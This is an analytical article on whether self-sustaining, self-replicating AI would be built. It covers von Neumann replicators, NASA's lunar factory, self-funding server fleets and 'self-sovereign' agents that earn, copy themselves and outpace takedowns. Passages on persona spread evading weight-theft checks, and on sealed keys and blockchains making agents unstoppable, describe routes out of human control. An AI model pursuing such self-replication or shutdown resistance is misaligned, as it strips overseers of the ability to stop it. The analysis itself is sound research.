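# Self-sustaining and self-replicating AI: whether it would be built, and what pushes towards it

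## What it means for an AI to sustain and copy itself

A self-sustaining AI secures for itself what it needs to keep running. A self-replicating AI can produce working copies of itself that can also copy themselves. Both terms cover systems of very different sizes. A small example is a software agent, a program that uses an AI model to plan and act, which earns enough money online to rent its own server. The largest would be a self-sufficient AI population, a group of AIs with mines, power stations, chip factories and robots that could go on copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. Researchers have built pieces of the small version, but nobody has built anything like a self-sufficient AI population.

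In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself, and in 1980 a NASA study considered how a factory on the Moon might do so. Interest has since spread to software, because language models can now operate a computer, hold cryptocurrency and rent a server. People disagree about whether anyone would create self-sustaining, self-replicating systems on purpose, or whether they might arrive step by step. They disagree partly because "autonomous", "self-sustaining" and "self-replicating" each cover several abilities that a system could have separately. An incentive to automate some piece of work is also not necessarily an incentive to build something that no owner controls.

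### Four separate abilities

The first ability is copying. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a risk assessment from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines self-replication as a model deploying a complete, working copy of itself onto other machines without human supervision. *Dalek* (2026), which describes a software machine that builds itself from its own description, has a stricter condition, that the offspring must carry the same description as the parent and be able to reproduce again. A computer worm can meet that condition without any income, means of repair or supporting industry.

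Paying one's own costs is a matter of accounts. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a paper named after its term for an agent that funds, copies and adapts itself without continuing human participation, write the condition as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

where E[R] is the revenue the agent can expect over some period. The costs over the same period are model calls, outside tools, server rental, transaction fees and the waste from failed attempts. A trading program that covers the rent on one server and never starts a second one would meet this condition. It would be a self-funding agent, and people would still make and maintain the hardware.

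Software can repair software, but only while the computer it runs on works. In one experiment in *Dalek*, the machine rebuilds a damaged part of itself from its stored description. Repairing hardware requires something that can physically handle the parts. A robot that replaces failed drives in the rack that directs it could repair its own hardware, even if it bought every drive and never assembled a second rack.

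Producing everything one depends on is the most demanding of the four, and even it can occur without the others. An industrial complex could make every kind of part it contains while human mechanics fit the parts and human managers decide whether to build another complex. The machinery would then have full production but would neither repair nor copy itself.

Software can also pay for its own servers and copy itself without any intelligence. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes EternalSeedBox, a fleet of rented servers that share openly licensed videos. Each server holds a Bitcoin wallet. Every twelve hours, it calculates how many more days of rent it can afford and follows a fixed set of rules. If its lease has under 30 days to run, it extends the lease. If it has enough bitcoin to spare, it rents another server, installs its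 own code there and transfers 40% of its remaining bitcoin. With under two days left, it sends its bitcoin to the richest server it can detect and lets the lease lapse.

The two researchers ran this code against replicas of the Bitcoin network and of the server marketplace. With a lump sum of €10,000, the fleet grew to 33 servers before the money ran out on day 153. With simulated income, it kept between 40 and 80 servers running over 510 days, through 268 births and 190 deaths. These runs are decent evidence that the copying works, but they don't show whether anyone would pay for the service, since the income was an input.

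### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

A machine that builds a copy of itself seems to face a regress. It needs a plan of itself. The plan is part of the machine, so it seems that the plan must contain a plan of the plan, and so on without end. Von Neumann's scheme avoids this. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a book-length survey of the field, set it out with four components:

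- a constructor, A, which builds any machine whose description it receives;
- a copier, B, which duplicates a description;
- a controller, C, which switches the other two on in turn;
- a description of these three working parts, written φ(A+B+C).

The controller first starts the copier, which duplicates the description without interpreting it. The controller then starts the constructor, which reads the description as instructions and builds a new constructor, copier and controller. Finally, the controller attaches the duplicate description to the new machine, so there are now two copies of (A+B+C) + φ(A+B+C). This avoids the regress because the description covers only the working parts, and the copier reproduces the description itself. Molecular biologists later found the same double use in living cells, which both copy their DNA and translate it into the machinery that does the copying.

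In this scheme, if the description also covers another device D, each generation builds D along with itself. D may be a useful product or a new feature that descendants inherit. Von Neumann was interested in this inheritance. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he considered replication alone trivial, since crystals do it, and was looking for the level of complexity above which machines could evolve.

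Cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change state by a fixed rule, show that replication can be trivial. *Fully self-directed replication* (2019), a post on the mathematics blog Complex Projective 4-Space, describes a rule of Edward Fredkin's that copies any pattern, even a photograph of Fredkin. The rule does all of the copying, whatever the pattern contains. In Christopher Langton's self-replicating loops, by contrast, a string of instructions circulates inside the pattern, directs the building of a new loop and then passes into it. It therefore helps to ask how much of the copying a supposed replicator does itself and how much its surroundings do.

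Von Neumann's machine also depends heavily on its surroundings, because it works in a stockroom of ready-made parts. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, quotes his advice to choose parts "neither too large nor too small". If the parts are whole machines, nothing is left to explain, and if they are atoms, the question becomes one of chemistry. How hard it is for an AI to copy itself also depends on what it starts with. Software in a data centre has powered computers with an operating system already installed, so making a copy may take a few commands. An AI that had to begin with ore and sunlight would need to build a large part of modern industry to copy itself.

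### Closure

Closure is the share of its own parts, materials, energy and information that a replicating system can supply itself. Engineers who study self-replication call what it must get from outside "vitamin parts", after the vitamin C that humans must eat because their bodies cannot make it.

Suppose a machine weighs 1,000 kg and can make 950 kg of the parts for another like it. Its closure by weight is 95%, and people ship in the other 50 kg. One tonne of shipped parts is then enough for 20 machines. If c is the closure, each kilogram shipped in is enough for 1/(1 − c) kilograms of machine, or 10 kg at 90% closure and 25 kg at 96%. On the Moon, this would save much of the cost of freight. Freitas and Merkle report estimates of 90–96% for some kinds of manufacturing in space, though none of those systems was meant to replicate itself.

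A machine with 95% closure needs fewer imports than one with 50%, but it depends on its suppliers just as fully. Starting from one machine with 95% closure, ten doublings produce 1,023 new machines, which need about 51 tonnes of imports. If the supplier can send only one tonne a year, the population can grow by only 20 machines a year, however fast the machines work. If the supplier stops altogether, growth ends when the stock runs out, and the existing machines fail as their imported parts wear out.

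Measuring closure by weight is also misleading, because the missing 5% is usually the hardest part to make. Electronics are an extreme case. A chip-making machine weighing several tons produces chips weighing ounces, and Freitas and Merkle put the ratio of machine to product at roughly 35,000 to 1. They also cite the view that microelectronics comes first on everyone's list of vitamin parts. They expect the problem to disappear with molecular manufacturing, in which tiny arms would assemble products from atoms or molecules, but their figures for it come from a design on paper. An AI that has to run on chips would therefore have difficulty reaching closure, because it needs the part that is hardest to make.

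The NASA study of 1980 tested a proposed self-replicating factory on whether it could make every part it needs, in sufficient quantity and fast enough. Filling any gap takes another machine, which has parts of its own that something must make, so the designer has to repeat the check. The factory also needs closure of energy and information, which means supplying both without outside help. A lunar factory that takes its orders from supervisors on Earth lacks full information closure even if it makes every part. Of these gaps, this is the one AI could most directly fill, by doing the supervising. Freitas and Merkle consider information closure already proven for simple replicators by computer viruses. A closed system can still take in sunlight and raw material, as long as it gathers them itself.

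### What a present AI system would have to copy

The obvious part of a language model to copy is its weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine how the model responds. The models that Liu and colleagues evaluated have between 27 billion and about a trillion weights, where the developer discloses a size. At one or two bytes per weight, the file would be roughly 27 gigabytes to two terabytes. A file that size is easy to move, but it is harder to get access to the file if the developer keeps it private, and to find processors with enough memory to run the model.

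Most agents consist of a model's weights and a program that gives the model instructions, stores its memory, connects it to tools and holds its passwords and keys. This program is often small, and an agent can copy it without copying the weights if every copy calls the same model over the internet. Such copies are easy to make, but each depends on an account with access to the model, and the company that provides the model can stop the original and all its copies at once by withdrawing access. Whether they count as "complete, functional" replicas depends on whether the model is considered part of the agent or a resource in its environment.

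The third candidate is a persona, the recognisable character that a model displays, including its manner, its stated values and its account of itself. A persona might run on a different model if someone gives that model the right instructions or trains it on examples. The copy may be only loosely similar, because the same instructions often produce a different character in a different model. Still, a persona could spread this way without any weights leaving anyone's computer, so an inspector looking for stolen weight files would not find it.

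Telling a copy from the original is also a practical problem, at least once agents hold money. In *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, Suzuki (2026) built a very small agent whose 416 weights are derived from a secret cryptographic key. At every step, a public blockchain (a shared ledger that many computers maintain) checks that the weights match the key, and rejects the agent if anyone has swapped them. Two programs with the same key therefore have the same weights, and the scheme treats a program with a new key as a new individual.

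### Autonomy of decision and independence of the operator

Suzuki's agent also illustrates a common confusion between protecting an AI from undetected tampering and making it independent of its operator. Nobody can alter the agent's weights unnoticed, but it runs on one computer, and Suzuki acknowledges that whoever operates that computer can halt or seize it. During its 2.36-day test run, the agent had to be resumed twice from the host machine.

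An agent has autonomy of decision if it chooses its next action without a person approving it. It has independence of the operator if the person who runs or owns its infrastructure cannot stop or redirect it. Companies selling "autonomous agents" usually mean autonomy of decision. *VET Your Agent* (2025) objects that an agent's autonomy is "nominal rather than real" if the host can override it, impersonate it or manipulate its output. This is right about control, but it seems too strong as a claim about what the word "autonomy" means, since an employee whom the boss can dismiss still makes decisions.

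An AI agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet still depends on whoever hosts it. An agent with $50,000 in a wallet that only it can open could pay rent without asking a sponsor, but if the hosting company closed its account, the program would stop and the money would sit unspent. Qu and colleagues note that shutting down a self-funding agent's instance can disable the agent whatever its balance. Copying would make the agent less dependent on any one host, since a second copy with another company would survive the loss of the first. Much would then depend on whether new copies start faster than the takedown rate, the number of running copies that people shut down per unit of time.

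Some designers try to build independence into the infrastructure. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative design, reserve the word "sovereign" for agents whose autonomy comes from the system they run on. These agents keep their keys in a sealed area of a processor, which even the person who deployed them cannot open, and transact on a blockchain that no single party can halt. Sealing protects the agent's secrets, but the processor's owner can still cut its power. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of the two technologies, write that sealed hardware provides confidentiality and integrity, and that blockchains stay available under attack.

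Hu and Fangting also point out that an agent can lose its owner even if the agent itself doesn't change. If the owner dies or loses the keys, the program carries on trading. An agent's independence therefore depends partly on other people, so tests of its abilities can't show whether it is independent.

### Hard cases

These distinctions have to cope with things that already exist, none of which needs advanced AI.

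| | Copies itself | Pays its own costs | Repairs its own hardware | Makes all it depends on | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer worm | Yes | No, its victims pay | No | No | Each machine's owner, one machine at a time |
| Bitcoin | No, people install it | Yes, it pays miners in its own coin | No | No | No single party |
| Cloud service adding copies under load | Usually not, outside software does it | No, the customer pays | No | No | The customer or the cloud company |
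| Factory without workers | No | Through its owner's sales | Perhaps in part | No | The owner |
| EternalSeedBox | Yes | Yes, while income lasts | No | No | Whoever controls its code |

The worm is a genuine self-replicator because it carries both its own code and the routine that transmits it. It also gets computing power by taking it, without earning anything, so an account of self-sustaining AI that considers only revenue is incomplete.

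Bitcoin is nearly the reverse of the agent with a wallet. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) notes that a Bitcoin miner, a computer that adds transactions to the ledger, follows a protocol, whereas an AI agent may revise its plans and choose whom to deal with. So Bitcoin has almost no autonomy in its decisions, but it still has considerable independence. Allen and colleagues find that it has had no major outage for well over a decade. It lasts because the protocol rewards people for buying machines, plugging them in and replacing them. A system can therefore be very hard to switch off even when humans do all its physical upkeep, provided enough of them profit from it.

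A cloud service that starts extra copies of itself when traffic rises seems to meet the Shanghai laboratory's definition, since complete working replicas appear on other machines with nobody watching. But a scheduler outside the service usually starts the copies, and they cannot start others, so the case is close to Fredkin's photograph. Qu and colleagues distinguish this kind of scaling from reproduction, in which each new instance runs independently and can earn, adapt and reproduce in turn. If an engineer moved the scheduler inside the service, every copy could start more. That would be full self-replication, though the customer could still end it by cancelling the account.

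A factory without workers makes cars or phones, not factories. Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, begun in 1918, came close to making every part of a car from Ford's own ore, coal and rubber, but it did not make copies of itself. American factories taken together do produce more factories. Freitas and Merkle argue that an economy that makes all of its own structure counts as self-replicating, whether humans or machines control it. By that definition, a fully automated, self-expanding industry could be self-replicating and still be owner-controlled automation, meaning machinery that needs little labour but that an owner can direct and switch off.

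EternalSeedBox has no operator after the first server, which makes it look like the most independent of these programs, but anyone with the right to edit its public code repository could currently shut down every server with one line of code. Each server checks the repository once a minute and installs whatever it finds, so a single change there updates all of them, according to Dogariu and Pouwelse. They mention that a voting system is in development to replace this arrangement.

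### The argument in premises

The case for expecting self-sustaining or self-replicating AI comes down to three premises:

1. Someone is able to build such a system.
2. Some of those who are able would gain by building it, in money, power, knowledge or satisfaction.
3. For at least one of them the deterrents fail, whether these are laws, costs, technical countermeasures or fear of losing control.

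If all three hold, somebody will probably build one, since it takes only one builder. Suppose a thousand people could each release a self-replicating agent, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99%. However, this result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If all thousand need the same few cloud companies, or lack the same skill, a single obstacle stops them all.

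The premises must also be true of the same actor and the same kind of system. A large company may have the skill but also a lot to lose, while a hobbyist with nothing to lose may have too little skill. Evidence that a program can rent a server is little evidence that AI could run a chip factory. A company's interest in cutting labour costs supports the premise about gain only for automation that the company still controls, unless it has some other reason to give up control. The premise about gain is not needed if the system emerges from many small steps, or from selection among programs that happen to persist, without anyone wanting the final result. A system that gets built may also fail to last, as with the fleet that ran out of money on day 153.

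How much a society would give up by refusing to build self-sustaining or self-replicating AI depends on whether the benefits people expect from AI, such as new medicines or cheaper goods, require it. If they do, refusing means giving up a lot, and the motive to build is stronger. A society would lose little by refusing if it could get most of those benefits from tool AI, which answers questions or performs bounded tasks and has no lasting aims or resources of its own, though somebody might still build AI that sustains or copies itself.

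## Research programmes that aim at self-maintaining machines

One reason to expect self-sustaining AI is that researchers in several fields already want machines that maintain or copy themselves. People who study artificial life want evolution that keeps producing new things. Space engineers want to launch less weight, roboticists want robots that need fewer mechanics, and some cognitive scientists think a machine cannot be a real agent unless it keeps itself going. If these researchers are working towards the same machine, it might get built without any company setting out to sell it. That depends on how much their aims overlap and how far each field has got. It also matters whether any of them needs a machine that its owner can't control.

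### Artificial life

Researchers in artificial life study living processes by building systems that have them, usually in software. In the early 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which short programs copied themselves. Occasional copying errors made some offspring differ from their parents. The programs competed for memory and processor time, and those that copied themselves faster left more descendants. Ray wrote only the first program, but parasites evolved from it that had lost their own copying instructions and used a neighbour's instead. Hyper-parasites then evolved that exploited the parasites. Avida, which followed a few years later, also gave programs extra processor time for solving logic problems, so selection could favour skills other than copying.

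Evolution in both systems was active at first and then stalled. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, attribute this to fixed rules and an unchanging environment. They cite earlier work which found that such systems "rapidly adapt to and exhaust the possibilities of a fairly simple environment". Researchers had hoped for open-ended evolution, which keeps producing novelty without a built-in stopping point, as life on Earth has done for billions of years.

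Some researchers concluded that digital organisms need an open environment, one that keeps exchanging energy or information with the outside world. Hu and Rong argue for this partly on thermodynamic grounds: an isolated system runs down, whereas the Earth takes in sunlight and gives off heat. This argument seems weak, since any computer running Tierra also takes in electricity and gives off heat. Their better argument is that Tierra gave its programs a limited number of ways to survive, while the internet has markets and people that keep changing and so could keep supplying novelty. But a much richer simulation might supply enough novelty without anyone releasing digital organisms onto the internet. The fact that two closed systems stalled also doesn't show that an open one would do better. Spore.fun, an open system in which AI agents paid for their computing by issuing cryptocurrency tokens,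 ran for only five generations and did not produce open-ended evolution.

Still, this line of research gives scientists a motive to put self-replicating software where they can't fully control it. A biologist who wants to study how organisms cope with an unpredictable environment can't also control everything that happens to them. Hu and Rong describe Spore.fun as evolving beyond its creators' control, and find it interesting partly for that reason. But the programs in these experiments don't need to maintain hardware. Tierra's parasites ran on a computer that Ray maintained, and the Spore.fun agents rented theirs.

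### NASA's self-replicating lunar factory

Space engineers became interested in self-replicating machines because of cost. In 1979 a working group of NASA advisers considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting from 100 tons of machinery. According to Freitas and Merkle, the group estimated that ordinary machinery would take 6,000 years, while machinery that could also copy itself would take less than 20. Robert Frosch, who then ran NASA, promoted the idea in a speech that year and said developing it might take a decade or so.

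The leaders of the summer study that followed in 1980 had informally decided to avoid fully self-replicating systems as too controversial. In the third week Frosch joined the discussions and insisted that somebody examine such systems, and four participants formed a separate team to do it.

NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) describes a 100-ton "seed" factory that would land on the Moon and unfold into a disc 120 metres across. Mining robots would dig up lunar soil and carry it to a chemical plant, which would separate the useful elements. Other machines would cast and cut these into parts, and assembly robots would put the parts together. A roof of solar cells would supply the power, and a central computer would coordinate the work. After a year of unpacking, the factory would produce another 100 tons of its own components each working year.

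The team picked both numbers as trial values. A hundred tons was roughly what four Apollo missions could have carried to the Moon, and it lay between the figures in earlier proposals. The team's estimates for the separate components added up to between 63 and 146 tons, with a power demand of 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. The team called these "only crude estimates" and the design a proof of principle.

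Its growth figures depend heavily on one assumption. If each factory builds one copy a year, the number of factories after T working years is

N = 2^(T−1)

because the first year goes on unpacking. After ten working years there would be 512 factories, producing 51,200 tons a year. The team's headline figure was about a million tons a year, some 24 times as much. To get it, the team assumed that all existing machines work together on each new unit, so that every unit starts contributing sooner, much as savings grow faster when a bank adds interest daily instead of yearly. By year 18 the two assumptions give 13 million and 3.7 billion tons a year. The team's table also allows two calendar years for each working year, presumably because a solar-powered site on the Moon is dark half the time. The million tons would therefore take 20 calendar years.

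The team calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process, per kilogram of its own mass, to reach closure. A factory that used only 18 chemical elements could obtain all of them from 45 kg of soil, while one that used the 84 elements of American industry would need 2,984 kg. Either factory could reach 90% closure with 14 kg or less. The last tenth required so much more soil that the team thought it might be cheaper to ship those materials from Earth. These figures cover only obtaining the elements, not the harder problem of turning silicon into microchips.

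The team wanted the owner to keep control of the factory. The team proposed a plant that people could reprogram remotely, and considered versions in which workers on Earth would operate the machines directly or supervise them.

The study cost less than $1 million, and its proposal went no further. Frosch left when the administration changed in 1981, and the new leadership chose not to fund the factory. An attempt to interest the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic research, also failed. Most of this account comes from Freitas and Merkle, and Freitas was one of the four team members, so he may be inclined to blame institutional resistance. But they also quote an engineer who heard from robotics managers that self-replication was too difficult, would take too long and "was not necessary anyway" for the scientific missions they were planning. The last reason counts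 most against the idea that space exploration will lead to self-replicating machines, since an agency that wants to photograph Saturn only needs to send a camera.

Interest in large-scale industry in space has revived. Centauri Dreams (2017), a website about interstellar flight, describes a proposal by Philip Metzger and colleagues to send nearly self-replicating robots to the Moon and build up an industry from there. In February 2026 Elon Musk wrote that his company SpaceX was now concentrating on "a self-growing city on the moon", as Bloomberg Government's *Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away* (2026) reports. He told investors in August that robots would help SpaceX build lunar factories, which would at first make components for AI satellites. According to The Indian Express' *SpaceX plans to build factories on the Moon, says Elon Musk*, the company hasn't given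 detailed plans for the robots.

Musk has also said that the first self-replicating probe would consist of about a million Optimus robots, the humanoid model that Tesla is developing, and a gigawatt of solar power, according to a news item on the trading platform Webull. If each robot weighed 50 kg, the robots alone would weigh 50,000 tonnes, about 500 times as much as NASA's seed. The power supply would be nearly 600 times the NASA team's working figure of 1.7 megawatts. The team wrote in 1982 that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown, and it still seems to be, given how far apart these estimates are. SpaceX, which had revenue of $7.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, can fund far more development than a summer study could. But Musk's remarks are statements of ambition, and a company that wants its factories to make satellites has every reason to keep control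 of those factories.

### Robots that use parts of other robots

*Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024; published in Science Advances in 2025) describes robots that grow by adding parts from their surroundings or from each other. Wyder and colleagues set two conditions for calling this a metabolism. First, the robot must do the physical work itself, with help only from robots made of the same components. Second, it may take in only energy and material from outside, and the material must be robots or robot parts.

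The robots are built from Truss Links, motorised bars that are 28 cm long, can stretch to 43 cm and have a magnet at each end. Alone, a link can only crawl forwards and backwards. In the main demonstration, six links formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which then joined to make a flat shape with a tail. It crawled off a ledge, leaned against an obstacle and folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it at least 66.5% faster down a slope.

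The robots could also replace a part. When the battery of the walking stick ran low, the robot attached itself to a fresh link, let the old one roll down the slope, then picked up the new one and walked on. In another experiment, a finished robot reached through a slot in a platform and lifted a flat arrangement of links so that they could close into a tetrahedron.

The links depended heavily on people. An operator controlled them from a keyboard in every physical experiment, sometimes by triggering pre-programmed movements. The researchers built the links from more than $200 of materials each, supplied charged batteries, and made a carpeted track with the right slopes, ledge and obstacle. Folding into a tetrahedron took 37 attempts, during which the researchers kept adjusting the track while the operator learned to steer. Lifting other links into shape took 61 trials, and worked three times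 out of ten after the last change to the apparatus.

Wyder and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of 20 minutes in which the links moved at random, to see what would happen without an operator. The flat shape with a tail appeared in 44.3% of the runs, but the tetrahedron never did. They argue that it would have appeared with enough runs, so links could grow even by moving at random. This may be true, but there is little basis for estimating how long it would take, because their evidence that the step is possible comes from a person who had practised it.

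The repair was also limited. The robot swapped one complete link for another, and no robot mended a motor or made a magnet. By von Neumann's standard the links are too large, since each is already a working robot. In the first stage of the NASA team's plan, a computer with mechanical arms would assemble another from ready-made sections. Later stages would start from separate chips, motors and gears, then from metal bars that the system would have to make into parts, and finally from raw soil. More than forty years after that plan, robot metabolism is still around the first stage, and a person operates the robots from a keyboard.

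Columbia Engineering's *Robots that Grow by Consuming Other Robots* lists grants from the National Science Foundation and from DARPA, the American military's research agency. In it, Hod Lipson, who runs the laboratory, argues that "robots must ultimately learn to take care of themselves" because society is handing them more and more work and can't rely on humans to maintain them all. Wyder and colleagues call the applications distant but inevitable.

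This argument supports automated maintenance better than it supports robots that maintain themselves. A delivery company with ten thousand robots could send the broken ones to a depot, where other robots would repair them with parts from a supplier. That would solve Lipson's problem, and the company could still switch everything off. The case for self-repair is stronger far from any depot, such as in a disaster area or on another planet, which is where Wyder expects the first uses. He and his colleagues say that industry will adopt modular robots only after researchers have shown a business case, so they don't claim that the demand exists yet.

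### The argument from self-maintenance to agency

The cognitive scientists' reason is of another kind. For them, self-maintenance is part of what makes something an agent at all, so an AI without it would lack something essential however useful it was. The idea comes largely from enactivism, the view that thinking grows out of the activity by which a living thing keeps itself alive. A bacterium swims towards sugar, and sugar is good for the bacterium because it would fall apart without food. The argument runs roughly as follows:

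1. A system has goals of its own only if some outcomes are good or bad for the system itself.
2. Outcomes can be good or bad for a system only if it has to act in order to go on existing.
3. Present AI systems don't have to do this. Their designers choose the objective, and the hardware stays intact whether they do well or badly.
4. So present AI systems have no goals of their own and are not agents in the full sense.
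5. General intelligence requires goals of one's own, because otherwise nothing makes one fact more relevant than another.
6. So anyone who wants general intelligence has to build a system that maintains itself.

Few people defend all six steps. Veloz (2025), in *Toward aitiopoietic cognition*, argues mainly for the first four. He compares machine learning with autopoietic systems, which continually produce their own components, and finds that only autopoietic systems have goals that arise from their own need to survive. In 2019, the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed that engineers build robots from soft, vulnerable materials and give them homeostasis, the regulation that keeps a body's temperature, energy and other conditions within safe limits. They thought such a robot might have something like feelings, and so a reason to care about what it does.

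Kyambadde (2023), in *Replicating cognitive self-sufficiency to realize computational self-sufficiency in Artificial General Intelligence models*, also holds that general intelligence needs "self-sufficiency", but uses the term differently. His self-sufficient system gets the meaning of its symbols from its own contact with the world and controls its own actions. It doesn't have to repair or power itself. He begins with Tik-Tok, a clockwork man from the Oz books who has no feelings and can't wind himself up. Kyambadde considers the lack of feelings the problem, rather than the inability to wind himself up. So people who call for self-sufficient AI don't always mean AI that can survive without people.

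The obvious objection to the fifth premise is that language models already have abilities that supposedly required a living body. They plan, write software and reason about cause and effect, and none of them has to do anything to stay in existence. Veloz himself grants that a child or a visiting alien, judging only by what appears on the screen, would see no major difference between these systems and humans.

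The usual reply is that competence is not the same as agency. Hossaini (2025) argues in *Modelling the Threat from AI* that bacteria had agency billions of years before anything was intelligent, and that intelligence alone doesn't motivate a system to do anything. This reply may well save the first four premises, but only by giving up the fifth. Without the fifth, the argument no longer gives AI companies a reason to build self-maintaining systems, because if competence comes without agency, a company that wants competence can leave agency out.

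The second premise is doubtful too. Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of, would say that a system has a goal if the goal steers its behaviour in the right way. Some goals, such as a hunger striker's, are also plainly a person's own but have nothing to do with staying alive. A defender could answer that only a living creature could come to care about anything. But that is a claim about how goals arise, and the human case can't settle whether they could arise in another way.

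Someone who accepts the whole argument needn't build a machine that is independent of people. A cow maintains its own body, has its own goals and can reproduce, but it still belongs to a farmer. A robot with homeostasis could likewise have an off switch. It is also unclear whether self-maintenance has to be physical. If a simulated body with a simulated energy level is enough, researchers can test the idea safely on an ordinary computer. If the machine needs a real metabolism, the nearest existing examples are xenobots (small moving clusters of frog skin and heart cells) and similar clusters grown from human lung cells, both of which Veloz cites. These maintain themselves because living cells already do, so we can't learn much from them about how to get the same from silicon.

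Hossaini accepts the link between self-maintenance and agency but draws the opposite practical conclusion. He fears that machines that gather their own energy and produce their own replacements could spread like an invasive species, even if they aren't clever. He therefore wants engineering standards to stop machines from taking energy directly from their environment. This rule is probably too broad, since it would also prohibit a solar-powered weather station. He says that engineers around the world are already developing self-fuelling systems, but he also calls the field obscure, and his paper describes no machine that makes its own replacement.

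### How much these aims say about what will be built

Success in one of these fields wouldn't help the others much. Evolving better parasites in Tierra would not help refine aluminium on the Moon, and a lunar factory that ran perfectly would not convince enactivists that it cared about anything. Robotics is the main exception, since space industry would benefit from robots that can repair each other. Interest from several fields is therefore weaker evidence that such machines would be built than it first appears.

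Researchers' goals are a better guide to what will be built when those goals are cheap to achieve. One person with a computer can write a self-replicating program, so curiosity is enough, and artificial life researchers have produced such programs for decades. A lunar factory needs much more than curiosity. The head of NASA supported the idea and there was a design on paper, but it got no money for a prototype. It would probably need a buyer for what the factory makes, which SpaceX may turn out to be. Research grants already pay for small self-repairing robots and will probably pay for better ones, but mass production would need customers who prefer them to ordinary robots with a repair contract. The argument about agency is the weakest guide to what will be built, because the companies with the most money for AI are getting the abilities they want without it.

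## Software agents built to earn their keep and reproduce

A self-supporting software agent can rent a computer and buy access to a language model, so it doesn't need the mines and chemical plant that made NASA's lunar factory so expensive. Its main problem is earning enough to pay for the computer and the model. Several developers have released agents that try to do this, and some of the agents also start copies of themselves. The developers tend to describe their agents as independent of people. To judge that claim, readers need to know who set the agent up, who paid it and why, and whether anyone outside the project checked the claim.

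### The self-sovereign agent

Qu and colleagues argued in April 2026 that self-sovereign agents are a near-term possibility. They define such an agent as one that lasts over time, acts through digital channels and has four properties. It works without real-time oversight and obtains enough money or computing credit to need no fixed sponsor. It can move or copy itself between computers, which makes it hard for any single party to shut down. It can also adapt its own strategies and tools to new conditions.

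An agent could have some of these properties and lack others, so Qu and colleagues describe four levels, each of which adds one property.

| Level | What the agent can do | What can end it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with a sponsor's accounts and money | The sponsor stops the program or cancels its accounts |
| 2. Self-funding | Hold money and earn at least as much as it spends | Its host shuts it down, however much money it has |
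| 3. Replicating | Rent new servers and transfer its keys, memory and instructions to them | People shut down copies faster than new ones start |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Rewrite its strategies and code, test the changes and undo those that fail | No single party |

Real programs needn't pass through the levels in order, as computer worms show. Qu and colleagues assume that the developer chooses the agent's overall goal, such as making money, and that the agent never rewrites it. Their self-sovereign agent therefore pursues its developer's aims rather than its own, much like a business that keeps following its founder's instructions after the founder can no longer close it.

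How much power the developer loses depends partly on who holds the money. If all the copies share a wallet that the developer set up, the developer can hold them back by emptying it. If each copy has its own wallet and keeps everything it earns, the developer gives up both control and income. Qu and colleagues also describe a compromise in which each copy has its own wallet but pays the developer part of its surplus once its balance passes a threshold. The developer could then keep profiting even though nobody could stop the agents.

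### Covering costs

To fund itself, an agent needs expected revenue that at least covers its operating costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent takes on small jobs online. Each attempt costs $3 in model calls and tools, and 2.5% of attempts earn $200. Average revenue is then $5 per attempt, which leaves $2 after the cost of the attempt. If the server and other fixed costs come to $24 a day, the agent needs 12 attempts a day to break even.

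If only 1% of attempts succeed, each attempt brings in $2 on average, which is $1 less than it costs, so making more attempts only bankrupts the agent sooner. The agent needs a success rate of at least 1.5% to break even. A small difference in reliability can therefore determine whether an agent supports itself or goes bankrupt.

An agent that only breaks even on average will eventually go broke, like a gambler who plays a fair game against an opponent with unlimited money. With 12 attempts a day at a 2.5% success rate, the agent spends $60 a day and earns nothing on about 74% of days. If it starts with $600, it has roughly a 5% chance of running out of money before its first payment. To survive, it needs a steady surplus and a reserve. Qu and colleagues mention keeping reserves against failures, but their formal condition doesn't require any.

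Running costs vary widely. The Chinese company MiniMax reports that its M2.5 model can run for about a dollar an hour, or the $24 a day in the example. According to Qu and colleagues, OpenClaw, a popular agent program, can be extremely expensive to run because it uses the underlying model so heavily. They note that people have tried it on trading and freelance work, and they cite one builder's own report on LinkedIn that his agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a single week. That is about $29 a day, which would barely cover a model that costs a dollar an hour.

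### Outpacing takedowns

A population of agents persists, on Qu and colleagues' account, if

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

where λ_spawn is the rate at which new working copies start and λ_takedown is the takedown rate. If both are rates per existing copy, dividing the first by the second gives the number of new copies that an average copy starts before somebody shuts it down. The population grows if this number is above one and dies out if it is below one.

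For agents that rent their servers, this condition depends on the one about income. Suppose the agent in the example makes 18 attempts a day instead of 12, which leaves a surplus of $12 a day, and gives each new copy $600 to start with. It needs 50 days to save that much, so copies have to survive for more than 50 days on average for the population to grow. If hosting companies usually found and closed them within a month, the population would shrink even though every copy was profitable.

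The inequality also leaves out some ways that copies can fail. A copy can shut down because it runs out of money, even if no one takes it down. Copies that use the same hosting company or model provider can all fail on the same day, which makes an average takedown rate misleading. Copies would also compete for work. Qu and colleagues expect cheap agents to push down pay for freelancers, which would reduce the agents' own income too.

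### What developers have released

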